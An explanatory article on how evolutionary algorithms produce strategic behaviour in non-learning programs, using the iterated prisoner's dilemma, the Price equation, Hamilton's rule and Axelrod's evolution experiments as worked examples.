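# How mutation and selection produce strategic behaviour in programs that do not learn

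## How a program that never learns can acquire a strategy

An evolutionary algorithm copies the better-scoring programs in a population, with small random errors, and repeats this for many generations. No program needs to learn. Each follows the same rules throughout its run, so improvement appears only between generations. Engineers use the method to search for designs, the best-known being a satellite antenna. Biologists and game theorists use it to study how cooperation, retaliation or misleading signals can arise without anyone writing them into the code.

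Most of the vocabulary comes from biology. A *genome* is a heritable string of values that specifies a *control program*, which is the fixed rule, table, neural network or code that turns what an agent senses into what it does. A *mutation* is a random change to a genome during copying, and it occurs whether or not it helps. *Fitness* is the quantity that determines how many copies of a genome enter the next generation, and *selection* is the unequal copying that results.

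The idea is about as old as computing. Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and compared its structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. In the 1960s, Lawrence Fogel in the United States evolved small machines that made predictions. In the same decade, Ingo Rechenberg in Germany developed "evolution strategies", which mutate lists of real numbers. John Holland's "genetic algorithm" of the 1970s bred strings of symbols by mutation and by mixing two parents.

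### The evolutionary loop

Floreano and Keller (2010) describe the loop for robots in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*. The loop has the same parts for game-playing programs.

1. Random genomes. The experimenter fills a population with random strings, so the first generation behaves more or less aimlessly.
2. Translation. A fixed mapping turns each genome into a control program. One gene might set the strength of one connection in a robot's neural network, or one reply in a game.
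3. A life. Each program runs in its environment, which may contain walls, food, opponents or partners. Nothing that happens there alters the genome.
4. Scoring. A fitness function turns the life into a number, such as distance travelled without a collision or average points per game.
5. Selective copying. Genomes with higher scores leave more copies. *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, describes several ways to arrange this: draw parents at random with odds in proportion to fitness, hold small random tournaments and copy each winner, or keep only the top fraction. The last of these often converges fast, at the price of diversity.
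6. Mutation and recombination. Some copies receive random changes. In many versions two parents also exchange stretches of genome, an operation called crossover.
7. Repetition. The new genomes replace some or all of the old ones, and the cycle starts again.

Evolutionary robotics experiments vary widely in scale. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, compares one that bred three robot fish for ten generations with another that bred 1,000 foraging robots for 300 generations. Winfield also treats the mapping from genome to agent, the fitness function, the selection rule and learning during an agent's lifetime as separate design choices, so an experimenter can leave out learning and keep the rest.

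Nobody has to know in advance what a good program looks like. In one of the experiments that Floreano and Keller review, populations of 80 wheeled robots evolved to drive around a maze without hitting the walls, and most could do it in fewer than 100 generations. The robots were round and could drive equally well in either direction, and the fitness function favoured neither, but the best ones drove with the side that carried six of their eight distance sensors in front. Robots that drove the other way hit corners more often and left fewer copies.

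Turing hoped to speed up this slow process. He wrote that an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of the kind of mutation that would cure it. In the ordinary loop, nobody guides the mutations, so a program can come to fit its circumstances only through selection among chance changes, and this limits which strategies a population can reach.

### Four genes and a repeated game

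The standard test case for strategic behaviour is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The usual points are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection earns a player more whatever the other does: 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a player's move can depend on what the other did before, so defecting now can lose a player points later.

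A program that remembers only the last round can face four outcomes: CC, CD, DC and DD, with its own move written first. Four genes give its reply to each outcome, in that order. "Always defect" is DDDD. "Tit for tat", which repeats the other player's last move, is CDCD. A complete program also needs an opening move, which for tit for tat is C.

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod (1987) recounts in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that game theorists submitted 14 programs to the first, some of them intricate, and that the second drew 62 entries from six countries. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both.

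Suppose tit for tat meets an opponent that cooperates in every round except the third:

| Round | Gene in use | Tit for tat plays | Opponent plays | Points for tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | opening move | C | C | 3 |
| 2 | after CC: C | C | C | 3 |
| 3 | after CC: C | C | D | 0 |
| 4 | after CD: D | D | C | 5 |
| 5 | after DC: C | C | C | 3 |

The program punishes the defection once and then returns to cooperation, using the same table of replies in round 5 as in round 1. Each half of this behaviour depends on a single gene. The second letter makes the program retaliate, and changing it to C produces a program that, having opened with C, never defects. The third letter makes it forgive, and changing it to D produces CDDD, known as "grim trigger", which answers one defection by defecting for the rest of the game.

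A table this small has weaknesses, one of which appears when a player defects by mistake. Baek and Kim (2008), in *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game*, point out that one mistake between two tit-for-tat players sets off a chain of retaliation that lasts until another mistake ends it. The two take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If both players instead use the program CDDC, called "Pavlov", they both defect in the round after the mistake, then cooperate again because the program's reply to DD is C.

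Selection acts on total scores, so a program's success depends on which opponents it meets. Over ten rounds, two always-defect programs earn 10 points each, and two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 each. When the two kinds meet, tit for tat gets 9 and always defect gets 14. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match, but it has the higher average across the population once more than one in 17 opponents also play tit for tat.

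Turning DDDD into CDCD requires changing two letters, the first and the third. If each letter has a 1% chance of flipping when a genome is copied, both changes occur together in about one copy in 10,000, while a given single change occurs in about one in 100. Mutation is therefore more likely to reach CDCD in two steps, through either CDDD or DDCD. If both of these intermediates are present, crossover can produce CDCD without another mutation. When the two genomes are cut in the middle and their halves are swapped, one of the offspring is CDCD.

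A program that opens with D and replies D to everything never meets an outcome that begins with its own C, so its first two genes have no effect. Kim, Roh and Son (2014), in *Network Structures between Strategies in Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma Games*, catalogued all 32 combinations of an opening move and four replies and found only 25 distinct behaviours. Four of the 32 always defect, including CDDD with a D opening. The first step from always defect towards tit for tat can therefore change the genome without changing the behaviour, which gives selection nothing to act on. Even CDCD, if it opens with D, defects forever against a copy of itself, because its reply to DD is D. A lineage of pure defectors needs a third change, in the opening move, before two of its members can cooperate.

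Larger tables work in the same way; Axelrod evolved programs with 70 genes, enough to cover the last three rounds.

### Circumstances, memory and learning

Tit for tat does not learn whom to trust, though someone who watched only its moves might think it had, because it treats a cooperator and a defector differently. To see why this is not learning, it helps to distinguish three things that look alike from outside.

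The simplest strategy is behaviour that depends on circumstances. A rule such as "turn left when the right-hand sensor detects a wall" produces different actions in different places and needs no record of the past. Researchers who study animal behaviour make a similar distinction between responding to circumstances and learning. *Categorizing experience-based foraging plasticity in mites* uses "activational plasticity" for an immediate change in behaviour that relies on existing nerve circuits, and "developmental plasticity" for a change that follows experience after a delay, while new circuits form. Biologists typically call the second kind learning.

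Memory is a stored trace of earlier events. Tit for tat needs some because the present round contains no record of the last one, but two bits are enough to record which of the four outcomes occurred. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), a study of the model neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, describes a network by its state x(t), which changes quickly as signals circulate, and its connection strengths W(t), which change slowly or not at all. Two networks with identical connections and identical present input can respond differently because their states reflect different histories. This memory is finite, since a network of N on/off units with fixed inputs has at most 2^N states.

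Lifetime learning, in the narrow sense, is a change in an agent's control program caused by its own experience. A player would learn in this sense if it rewrote its third gene from C to D after ten betrayals. After a thousand rounds, tit for tat has updated its record of the last outcome many times, but its genome is still CDCD. Models of repeated games usually separate play from changes in strategy. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, for example, has a short time scale, on which individuals with fixed strategies play each other, and a long one, on which the strategies change according to the payoffs they earn. However, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* notes that a successful strategy may spread because its owners reproduce or because others imitate them, and an agent that imitates changes its rule during its life. Results from such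 models therefore apply to programs that never learn only when the long time scale represents reproduction.

Some researchers use "learning" more broadly. In 1994 Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer evolved recurrent neural networks, whose signals feed back into the network, to produce and pick up short sequences of bits. Blynel, who later extended the method to simulated robots in mazes, puts "learning" in quotation marks because the networks did this through their internal dynamics, without changing their connection strengths. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) uses the word without quotation marks for a related experiment from 2018. In that experiment, researchers first trained a network on many gambling tasks with two options and unknown odds. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's control program using rewards for its own actions. They then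 froze the connections and presented a new task, and the network still adapted to the new odds from trial to trial.

Turing asked how a machine's rules could change if they completely describe how it will react to any history. He answered that learning changes only less fundamental rules, which are valid temporarily, and he compared this to the Constitution of the United States. On this view, one can describe any learning machine as a fixed program with a changing memory, and the boundary between memory and learning depends partly on what one calls the program. The choice hardly matters for a four-gene table, because two binary digits of memory are too few to hold anything much that the program could learn. It matters more for a large recurrent network, which may adapt a little or a lot during its life even if its connections never change.

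### Strategy, cooperation, altruism and deception

These words normally suggest a mind at work. In evolutionary research they have definitions that refer only to behaviour and its effects.

In game theory, a strategy specifies which action to play given the history of the game so far, which is close to the definition in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*. Always defecting counts as a strategy in this sense, even though it ignores everything the other player does. More broadly, a strategy is a rule for acting that depends on the situation or on what others do, and neither sense implies an intention.

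Floreano and Keller define cooperation as an act that raises the fitness of both the actor and the recipient, and altruism as one that raises the recipient's fitness but lowers the actor's. The move called "cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma can be either, depending on what follows. Within a single round it is altruistic, because it benefits the other player and lowers the player's own score by 2 points against a cooperator or 1 against a defector. Against tit for tat over ten rounds, however, a player that always cooperates earns 30 points and one that always defects earns 14, so the same move benefits both players and counts as cooperation. Altruism in the strict sense needs a different explanation, since the actor never recovers the fitness it loses.

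*Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* gives three criteria for functional deception: the signal belongs to the sender's normal repertoire, the sender gives it outside its usual context, so the receiver is likely to misread it, and the receiver's typical response benefits the sender. A stricter version, which is more useful for evolved programs, also requires that the response harm the receiver. This excludes misunderstandings that do no damage.

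*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example in which males of high or low quality signal to females. A male gets 2 if the female mates with him and 1 if she does not. She gets 2 from a high-quality mate, 0 from a low-quality one and 1 if she refuses. If a low-quality male sends the high-quality signal and the female mates with him as a result, his payoff rises from 1 to 2 and hers falls from 1 to 0, ignoring any payoff he loses by sending the signal. These changes can be calculated without knowing what either of them believes or wants.

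Deception of this sort need not involve learning either. *Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging behaviour in wild mice, summarises four levels of deception that the psychologist Robert Mitchell distinguished. The first is inborn and permanent, like the spots on a daisy that resemble a female fly and attract males, which then pollinate the flower. The second is inborn behaviour triggered by a particular stimulus, such as a mouse freezing at the smell of a predator. The third consists of tricks that an animal has learned through reward, and the fourth of acts that it performs with the intention to deceive. A program whose rules are fixed for its lifetime can reach the first two levels. Most of the interesting cases are at the second, where the misleading signal appears only under some conditions.

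### Selection with and without a score

In the loop described above, the experimenter writes a fitness function, and software copies genomes according to their scores. Fitness is therefore a number calculated before any copying happens. The experimenter decides what earns points and whether the software copies a genome according to its own score or its group's total. Evolved programs meet the criterion as written, which may differ from what the experimenter intended.

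Selection can also work without a score. Floreano and Keller mention Tierra and Avida, computer ecosystems in which the evolving agents are pieces of code with no body. In Tierra, the code contains the instructions for copying itself. Memory is limited, so new copies displace old ones, and copying errors supply the mutations. Some programs leave more descendants than others before they disappear. A program's fitness is its number of descendants, which an observer can count afterwards. Experimenters often combine the two arrangements in Avida by giving self-copying programs extra running time for completing set tasks.

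Whether a population is scored affects what we can conclude from the strategies it evolves. When a scored population ends up cooperating, we have to ask how much of the cooperation was built into the scoring rule, which might, for instance, credit every member of a group for a joint success. An unscored population has no such rule, but its designer still chose the instruction set, the memory limit and the rule for removing old programs, and each of these favours some ways of surviving over others.

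## What mathematical theory predicts about selection among strategies

The same arithmetic describes how a population changes from one generation to the next, whether fitness is a score that an experimenter calculates or a count of descendants. George Price published its most general form in 1970, and Frank (2012) derives it in a few lines from the definition of an average in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

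### The Price equation

Choose any measurable property of the programs in a population and call its value z. Then

W × ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

W is the population's average fitness, and ΔZ is the change in its average value of z. The lowercase w is the fitness of a single program, and Δz is the average z of that program's offspring minus its own z. E is the average over all parents.

The first term on the right, the covariance of fitness and z, measures selection. It is positive when programs with a high z tend to leave more copies. The second term measures imperfect copying and is zero if every offspring matches its parent. It weights each parent by its fitness, because a program that leaves no copies passes on no errors. In an evolutionary algorithm the errors come from mutation and crossover, although Frank defines the term to include everything apart from selection.

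Take a population that contains only tit for tat and "always defect", and let every match last ten rounds. The scores are the same as in the earlier ten-round example, with the row player's total in each cell:

| | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Suppose 10% of the programs play tit for tat and the rest always defect, opponents meet at random, and programs leave copies in proportion to their scores. Let z be 1 for tit for tat and 0 for always defect, so that Z is tit for tat's share of the population. Tit for tat averages 11.1 points, always defect 10.4, and the population 10.47. The covariance between z and score is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.063. Dividing by 10.47 gives 0.006, so selection raises tit for tat's share from 10% to 10.6%. If 1% of its copies mutate into always defect, the second term lowers that share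 by about 0.1 percentage points.

The equation holds for any two generations, and some critics conclude that it explains nothing. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it a mathematical tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent. Frank accepts the word "tautology" but argues that the rearrangement is still useful because it separates selection from everything else. The critics are right that the equation predicts little by itself. In the example, the averages of 11.1 and 10.4 came from the table of scores, and without such a table nobody could calculate the generation after next.

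The same equation applies to groups, as Frank (2011) showed in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*. If z describes a whole group and w is the group's output, the first term measures selection between groups. The second term includes competition among the members, because that competition changes what the group passes on. A behaviour that helps the group but disadvantages the member that carries it makes the first term positive and the second negative, and it spreads only if the first is larger in magnitude.

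### Why a strategy's success depends on how common it is

To follow a population over many generations, theorists need a rule that gives each strategy's fitness in every possible mixture. The replicator–mutator equation combines such a rule with mutation:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ mⱼᵢ − φ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, fⱼ is the average payoff of strategy j against the current mix of strategies, φ is the average payoff of the whole population, and mⱼᵢ is the probability that a copy of j plays i. The sum counts all new copies of i, whatever their parents played, and the last term keeps the shares adding up to one. Without mutation, the right-hand side reduces to xᵢ(fᵢ − φ). This gives the plain replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads whenever it earns more than the average. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) gives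 both versions and notes that they describe very large populations, in which chance averages out.

Theorists also model mutation by adding a separate term to the replicator equation. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) explains that this term suits mutation in adults, while the form above suits mutation in offspring. Evolved programs mutate when they are copied, so the form above fits them better.

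An antenna performs equally well whatever other antennas are in the population. Tit for tat averages little more than 9 points when it is rare and nearly 30 when almost everyone plays it. If x is its share of the population, the averages are:

- Tit for tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x
- Always defect: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

Tit for tat is ahead when 17x is greater than 1, which gives the earlier figure of one in 17, or about 6%. It declines below that share, but above it each gain makes the next one larger, until tit for tat takes over. The threshold is low because tit for tat loses only one point by cooperating with a defector in the first round, while against another tit for tat it earns 16 points more than a defector would.

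Longer games lower the threshold further. With n rounds it is 1/(2n − 3), or one third for three rounds and about half a percent for a hundred. In a two-round game tit for tat never gets ahead. In an endless game the first round has no weight and the threshold disappears, as in the model in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015).

The calculation also assumes that no program can count the ten rounds. A program that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects scores 32 points against tit for tat, two more than tit for tat scores against itself. A four-gene table cannot count rounds, but larger programs might. Game theorists usually avoid this problem by making the end of the game uncertain, with a fixed chance w of another round after each one. With the usual payoffs, tit for tat can resist any defecting strategy if w is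 at least 2/3, according to the condition in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996).

### How a rare strategy can pass the threshold

A new tit-for-tat mutant begins as a single copy, far below the 6% share it needs to outscore defectors in a large population. In a small population, it may reach the required number by luck. Among 20 programs, the number in Axelrod's evolutionary runs, three tit-for-tat players are enough to outscore the defectors. If selection draws parents in proportion to score, a lone tit-for-tat mutant among 19 defectors leaves three or more copies about 6% of the time. Among 1,000 programs, it would need 61 copies, and selection would favour the defectors for most of the rise to that number.

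Clustering can help tit for tat spread in large populations too. If offspring stay near their parents, a program meets its own kind more often than it would under random matching. Suppose a fraction r of each program's matches are with its own kind and the rest are with random members of the population. When tit for tat is very rare, it averages 9 + 21r per match while defectors average 10, so it spreads if r exceeds 1/21 (just under 5%).

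Clusters can protect even programs that have no memory. Brembs describes a model by Martin Nowak and Robert May in which programs that always cooperate and programs that always defect occupy the squares of a board and play single rounds with their neighbours. Each square then goes to the highest scorer among its owner and neighbours. A lone cooperator disappears at once, but a block of four can survive, because each of its members touches more cooperators than any defector does.

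### Hamilton's rule

The fraction r is a simple case of relatedness, the central quantity in a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives it from the Price equation. Let p be 1 for a program that carries a gene for helping and 0 for one that does not, and let p′ be the same number for its partner. Helping costs the helper c and gives the partner b, so a program's fitness is

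w = a − cp + bp′

where a is what it would have without any helping. Putting this into the selection term of the Price equation gives

Cov(w, p) = −c Var(p) + b Cov(p, p′)

The variance of p is positive whenever the population contains both kinds of program, so dividing by it does not change the sign. The result is positive, and helping spreads, if

rb > c, where r = Cov(p, p′) / Var(p)

Relatedness (r) is 0 when partners meet at random, 1 when everyone meets copies of itself, and 1/2 for full siblings. An act that lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3 therefore spreads among full siblings, since 1/2 × 3 is more than 1, but not among half-siblings, for whom r is 1/4. McGlothlin, Wolf and colleagues (2014) point out in *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications* that r covers genetic resemblance from any cause, including recognition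 of other carriers of the gene. Altruism in the strict sense can evolve this way because the gene spreads through the other carriers that the act helps.

The derivation assumes that copying errors do not raise or lower the gene's frequency, which removes the second term of the Price equation. It also assumes that the gains and losses from helping add together, so that help is worth the same whether or not the recipient is also a helper.

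Reciprocity breaks the second assumption. In the ten-round game, two defectors earn 10 each. Switching to tit for tat costs a program 1 point if its partner defects, and having a tit-for-tat partner brings a defector 4 points. When both play tit for tat, each gets 17 points on top of the sum of those effects. Van Veelen's rule for such cases adds a term for the joint effect, and with these numbers it becomes

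4r + 17[r + (1 − r)x] > 1

With random matching, r is 0 and the condition is x > 1/17. When tit for tat is very rare, x is close to 0 and the condition is r > 1/21. The invasion threshold and the effect of clustering are therefore two cases of one rule. With b = 4 and c = 1, Hamilton's original version would give a threshold of 1/4 for r, about five times the correct value of 1/21.

Biologists have argued for decades over how general the rule is. Van Veelen quotes one side as holding that it "almost never holds" and the other that it is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". Those who consider it fully general define b and c as the slopes of the best linear fit to the fitnesses in the population. The rule then always gives the right direction of change, but the slopes may shift as the population changes. Van Veelen replies that many other rules also give the right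 direction, including one that leaves out social effects, so a rule can be correct without being informative. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, adds that anyone who can fit the slopes already knows, without the rule, whether the trait increased.

*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) defends the wider theory behind the rule against other critics, who argue that it cannot explain extreme altruism in social insects. Its slopes describe the effects of small departures from the population's average behaviour, and can change with that average. This approximation is reasonable when a mutation makes an animal slightly more helpful, but poor for the choice between tit for tat and always defect, where a single gene table can double a player's score. Experimenters who evolve programs can avoid much of the argument by fixing b and c themselves,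 as roboticists did when they tested the rule.

### Mutation–selection balance

Selection rarely removes an inferior strategy for good, because mutation keeps producing it. In his 2011 article, Frank derives the level at which the two processes cancel out. Let y be the share of the inferior variant, μ the fraction of normal copies that mutate into it, and s its proportional disadvantage in fitness. Each generation, mutation adds μ(1 − y) and selection removes sy(1 − y). The two are equal when

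y = μ/s

Always defect earns 14 against tit for tat, which earns 30 against itself, so always defect's disadvantage s is 16/30 in a population that mostly plays tit for tat. If 1% of copies mutate into always defect, that strategy settles at about 1.9% of the population. A smaller disadvantage allows a larger share. If s is less than the mutation rate μ, mutation destroys the better strategy faster than selection can restore it, so a population cannot keep a behaviour that is only slightly useful and easily broken.

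"Always cooperate" has no disadvantage among tit-for-tat players. Everyone cooperates in every round and earns 30, so s is zero and selection does not reduce the variant's share. Biologists call such a variant neutral, and its share drifts up or down by chance.

### Why no strategy is permanently safe

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, outperforms any rare mutant. Axelrod had argued that reciprocal strategies could be stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum proved in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987) that no strategy without random choices can be stable against every mixture of mutants. According to Brembs, the proof applies whenever the chance of another round is above a threshold, which is 1/3 with the usual payoffs.

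Brembs illustrates the argument with two variants of tit for tat. "Tit for two tats" retaliates only after two defections in a row. "Suspicious tit for tat" opens with a defection and then copies its opponent. Tit for tat and tit for two tats always cooperate with each other, so selection cannot favour either until a third strategy appears. Suspicious tit for tat does badly among tit-for-tat players, but recurrent mutation can keep a few suspicious players in the population. Over ten rounds, tit for tat and its suspicious variant take turns defecting and earn 25 points each. Against the same suspicious opponent, tit for two tats keeps cooperating after the opening defection and earns 27, so it has a small advantage over tit for tat and spreads.

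The proof assumes that players never make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that when every move has some chance of error, a strategy can be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Errors make unusual histories occur, so selection can act on replies that two perfect players would never use. However, the stable strategies need not be cooperative. In Nowak and Karl Sigmund's model with errors, which Brembs reviews, only always defect and grim trigger were stable.

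Neutral variants can also let defectors invade. Suppose unconditional cooperators become more common by drift in a population of tit-for-tat players. A defector earns 14 points from each tit-for-tat player and 50 from each unconditional cooperator. Once more than four ninths of the population cooperate unconditionally, a defector averages more than the 30 points the others earn from one another, so defection spreads, although it could not have invaded tit for tat directly. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that if the game is likely enough to continue, some neutral mutant can enter any equilibrium population and let a second mutant invade.

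Populations can also escape from defection through neutral drift. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018) gives an example. Among programs that always defect, suspicious tit for tat also defects in every round, so it does equally well and can become more common by chance. A third strategy that cooperates twice before copying its opponent can then prompt suspicious tit for tat to cooperate. Over ten rounds, this third strategy spreads if suspicious tit for tat makes up more than 2/19 of the population, or about 11%.

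García and van Veelen tested the theory with simulated populations of finite automata, programs that move between numbered internal states in response to an opponent's moves. The automata could grow to any size. Average payoffs rose and fell repeatedly as cooperation spread and collapsed. In populations of more than 500, over 80% of the moves away from an equilibrium began with neutral mutants, and in populations of 1,000, all of them did. This suggests that more elaborate strategies would not end the cycles, since larger programs also have neutral variants.

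### Cycles and chaos

Mutation can drive such cycles even in an infinite population, where chance plays no part. Toupo and colleagues studied always defect, tit for tat and always cooperate, with a small deduction from tit for tat's payoff because it is more complex. Without mutation, the defectors always took over. The researchers then let one strategy mutate into one other, such as tit for tat into always cooperate. For each of the six possible one-way mutations, some combinations of mutation rate and payoff deduction allowed the population to cycle indefinitely from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection.

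A population that cycles among strategies need not spend equal time near each one. Toupo and colleagues describe earlier work by Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Nowak in which finite populations with the same three strategies spent nearly all their time close to tit for tat. Faster mutation can stop the cycling. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) models cooperators, defectors and players who exclude defectors from the group. In this model, the oscillations disappear above a critical mutation rate and the population settles into a fixed mixture.

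With more strategies, the fluctuations can become chaotic, never settling into a regular pattern, and tiny differences in the starting mixture eventually lead to very different outcomes. Nowak and Sigmund found such chaos in their model with errors, which contained all 16 four-gene tables. Each generation, they added a tiny, equal amount of every strategy. At one low rate of addition, four strategies almost died out while others oscillated widely. Whenever tit for tat became common, Pavlov and a more forgiving table, CDCC, displaced it. An exploiter, DDDC, then invaded them and gave way to always defect and grim trigger. Tit for tat could then invade those two. When errors were frequent, the oscillations ended and the defecting strategies dominated.

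### What the models assume about mutation

Nowak and Sigmund's method makes every strategy available in every generation, whatever the population is playing. Imhof and colleagues allowed each of their three strategies to mutate into either of the others with equal probability. In models of this kind, any strategy on the list is one or two steps away from any other. The theory therefore shows which strategies would spread if they appeared, but not how long they would take to appear in a real population.

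The assumption is roughly right for the four-gene table. Among programs that open with D and always defect, the first and third genes can both drift from D to C without lowering the programs' scores, which produces suspicious tit for tat. Once more than 1/16 of the population plays suspicious tit for tat, a mutation in the opening move produces ordinary tit for tat, which spreads when games last ten rounds.

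García and van Veelen's automata mutate by gaining or losing a state, changing the move a state produces, or redirecting a transition between states. Enough of these changes can turn any automaton into any other, but the next mutants depend on the programs already present. García and van Veelen conclude that how mutation explores strategies may affect the level of cooperation more than how sophisticated the strategies are.

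Predictions also depend on which strategies a model includes. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) re-examined a game in which players may signal an intention to cooperate before they act. Their earlier model had four strategies, and the new one had all eight that the rules allow. When players interacted with neighbours on a grid, cooperation survived under a wider range of conditions with the full set. Much of the difference came from an omitted strategy that few modellers would have thought worth including. It never signals, defects against players who do, and cooperates with those who don't.

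Even with a complete list of strategies, the theory assumes that mutation can produce any of them in a single step. A robot's neural network has no gene for "copy the other's last move". To follow that strategy, the robot would have to recognise its partner, store what the partner did and act on that record. Each ability may be useless without the others, which may be why reciprocity failed to evolve in several experiments where it would have been advantageous.

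## Evolved strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

When a program plays a repeated game on a computer, the surrounding software identifies the opponent, stores the recent moves and looks up the reply, so mutation only has to change entries in a table. This makes the repeated, or "iterated", prisoner's dilemma well suited to studying which strategies selection can produce from random genomes.

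### Axelrod's experiment

After the two tournaments, Axelrod tested whether evolution could produce a strategy as good as tit for tat without a human author. He used eight entries from the second tournament as fixed opponents to represent the whole field, because a program's results against those eight accounted for 98% of the variation in tournament scores.

Each genome had 70 genes, and each gene was a C or a D. Three rounds can play out in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways, and 64 of the genes each specified the program's reply to one of them. A match begins without any history, so the other six genes specified both players' moves in three imaginary earlier rounds, which the program used to choose its first move.

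In every generation, each of 20 programs played a 151-round match against each of the eight opponents. A program with an average score mated once, one that scored a standard deviation above the average mated twice, and one that scored a standard deviation below it did not mate. Each pair of parents had two offspring, with an average of one crossover and half a mutation per genome. Axelrod started from random genomes, stopped after 50 generations and repeated the procedure 40 times. One run could therefore try about 1,000 of the roughly 10²¹ possible genomes.

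That was enough to equal the tournament winner. The median program ended up scoring about as well as tit for tat, and the evolved programs made the same choice as tit for tat 95% of the time. Five replies appeared in the vast majority of them:

| Last three rounds, oldest first (own move written first) | Evolved reply | Axelrod's description |
|---|---|---|
| CC, CC, CC | C | Don't rock the boat |
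| CC, CC, CD | D | Be provocable |
| DC, CD, CC | C | Accept an apology |
| CD, CC, CC | C | Forget |
| DD, DD, DD | D | Accept a rut |

In 11 of the 40 runs, the population did substantially better. Its median program scored at least 450 points, compared with 428 for tit for tat against the same opponents. Mutual cooperation in all 151 rounds would earn 453. These programs broke the apparent main lesson of the tournaments, which was never to defect first. They defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, then responded according to how the opponent reacted. They returned to cooperation with most of the opponents they could not exploit, and kept exploiting one that they could. They gained more points from this than they lost through reduced cooperation with two other opponents.

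None of the strategies people had submitted could do this. The behaviour looks like a deliberate test of the opponent, but the genome contains only a D for the opening move and different letters for the histories that can follow it.

Axelrod did not consider these programs better than tit for tat in general, because they had adapted to eight opponents in fixed proportions. If the opponents had also been subject to selection, the one that the programs exploited would have become rarer, and the advantage of exploiting it would have shrunk.

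The other 29 runs show how a population can get stuck. A program that plays like tit for tat can easily mutate to open with a defection, but this greatly lowers its score unless it also has the replies that make use of the opponent's reaction. The six genes for the imaginary history usually became uniform early in a run, and the rest of the genome then adapted to them. Different runs settled on different imaginary histories. Axelrod had not expected any program to do much better than tit for tat, and he needed many runs to discover that some could.

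Crossover may have helped some populations to assemble the parts of the better strategy. When Axelrod repeated the 40 runs with one parent per offspring instead of two, only five produced a population that did substantially better than tit for tat, compared with 11 of the original runs. The difference is significant at the 5% level in Axelrod's one-sided test, but a two-sided version gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the evidence is fairly weak.

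Evolved genomes also contain genes that have little effect on the score, because the three-round histories they correspond to hardly ever occur. These genes can still become uniform across a population, because all its members descend from a few ancestors that happened to share them. A gene that every surviving program shares is therefore not necessarily useful, and anyone who interprets an evolved table has to check which entries the program uses in play.

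### When the opponents evolve too

In ten more runs, Axelrod removed the eight fixed opponents, and each program played the other 19 members of its own population. Cooperation declined at first, but after ten or twenty generations both cooperation and average scores began to rise.

The initial decline occurs because a random table does not respond to its opponent in any consistent way. Against a player that cooperates half the time whatever happens, defecting earns an average of 3 points a round and cooperating earns 1.5. Selection therefore favours defectors until some programs happen to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. These programs do well with one another and lose little to defectors, so they spread once they pass the invasion threshold, only a few individuals in a population of 20.

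Reciprocators evolved in these populations even though nobody put one in and no fixed set of human-written opponents rewarded them. But 50 generations is too short to show whether cooperation lasts, and the theory of neutral drift suggests that it would eventually have collapsed and then recovered.

### Mistakes and longer memories

Axelrod fixed the memory at three rounds, but Kristian Lindgren let it evolve in a model published in 1991. The economist W. Brian Arthur describes the model's rules in *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*. A fixed number of players each follow a set of instructions, and every strategy plays every other in each generation. Successful strategies replicate and unsuccessful ones die. Players occasionally make mistakes. Besides the usual small mutations, one mutation lets a strategy take account of moves further back.

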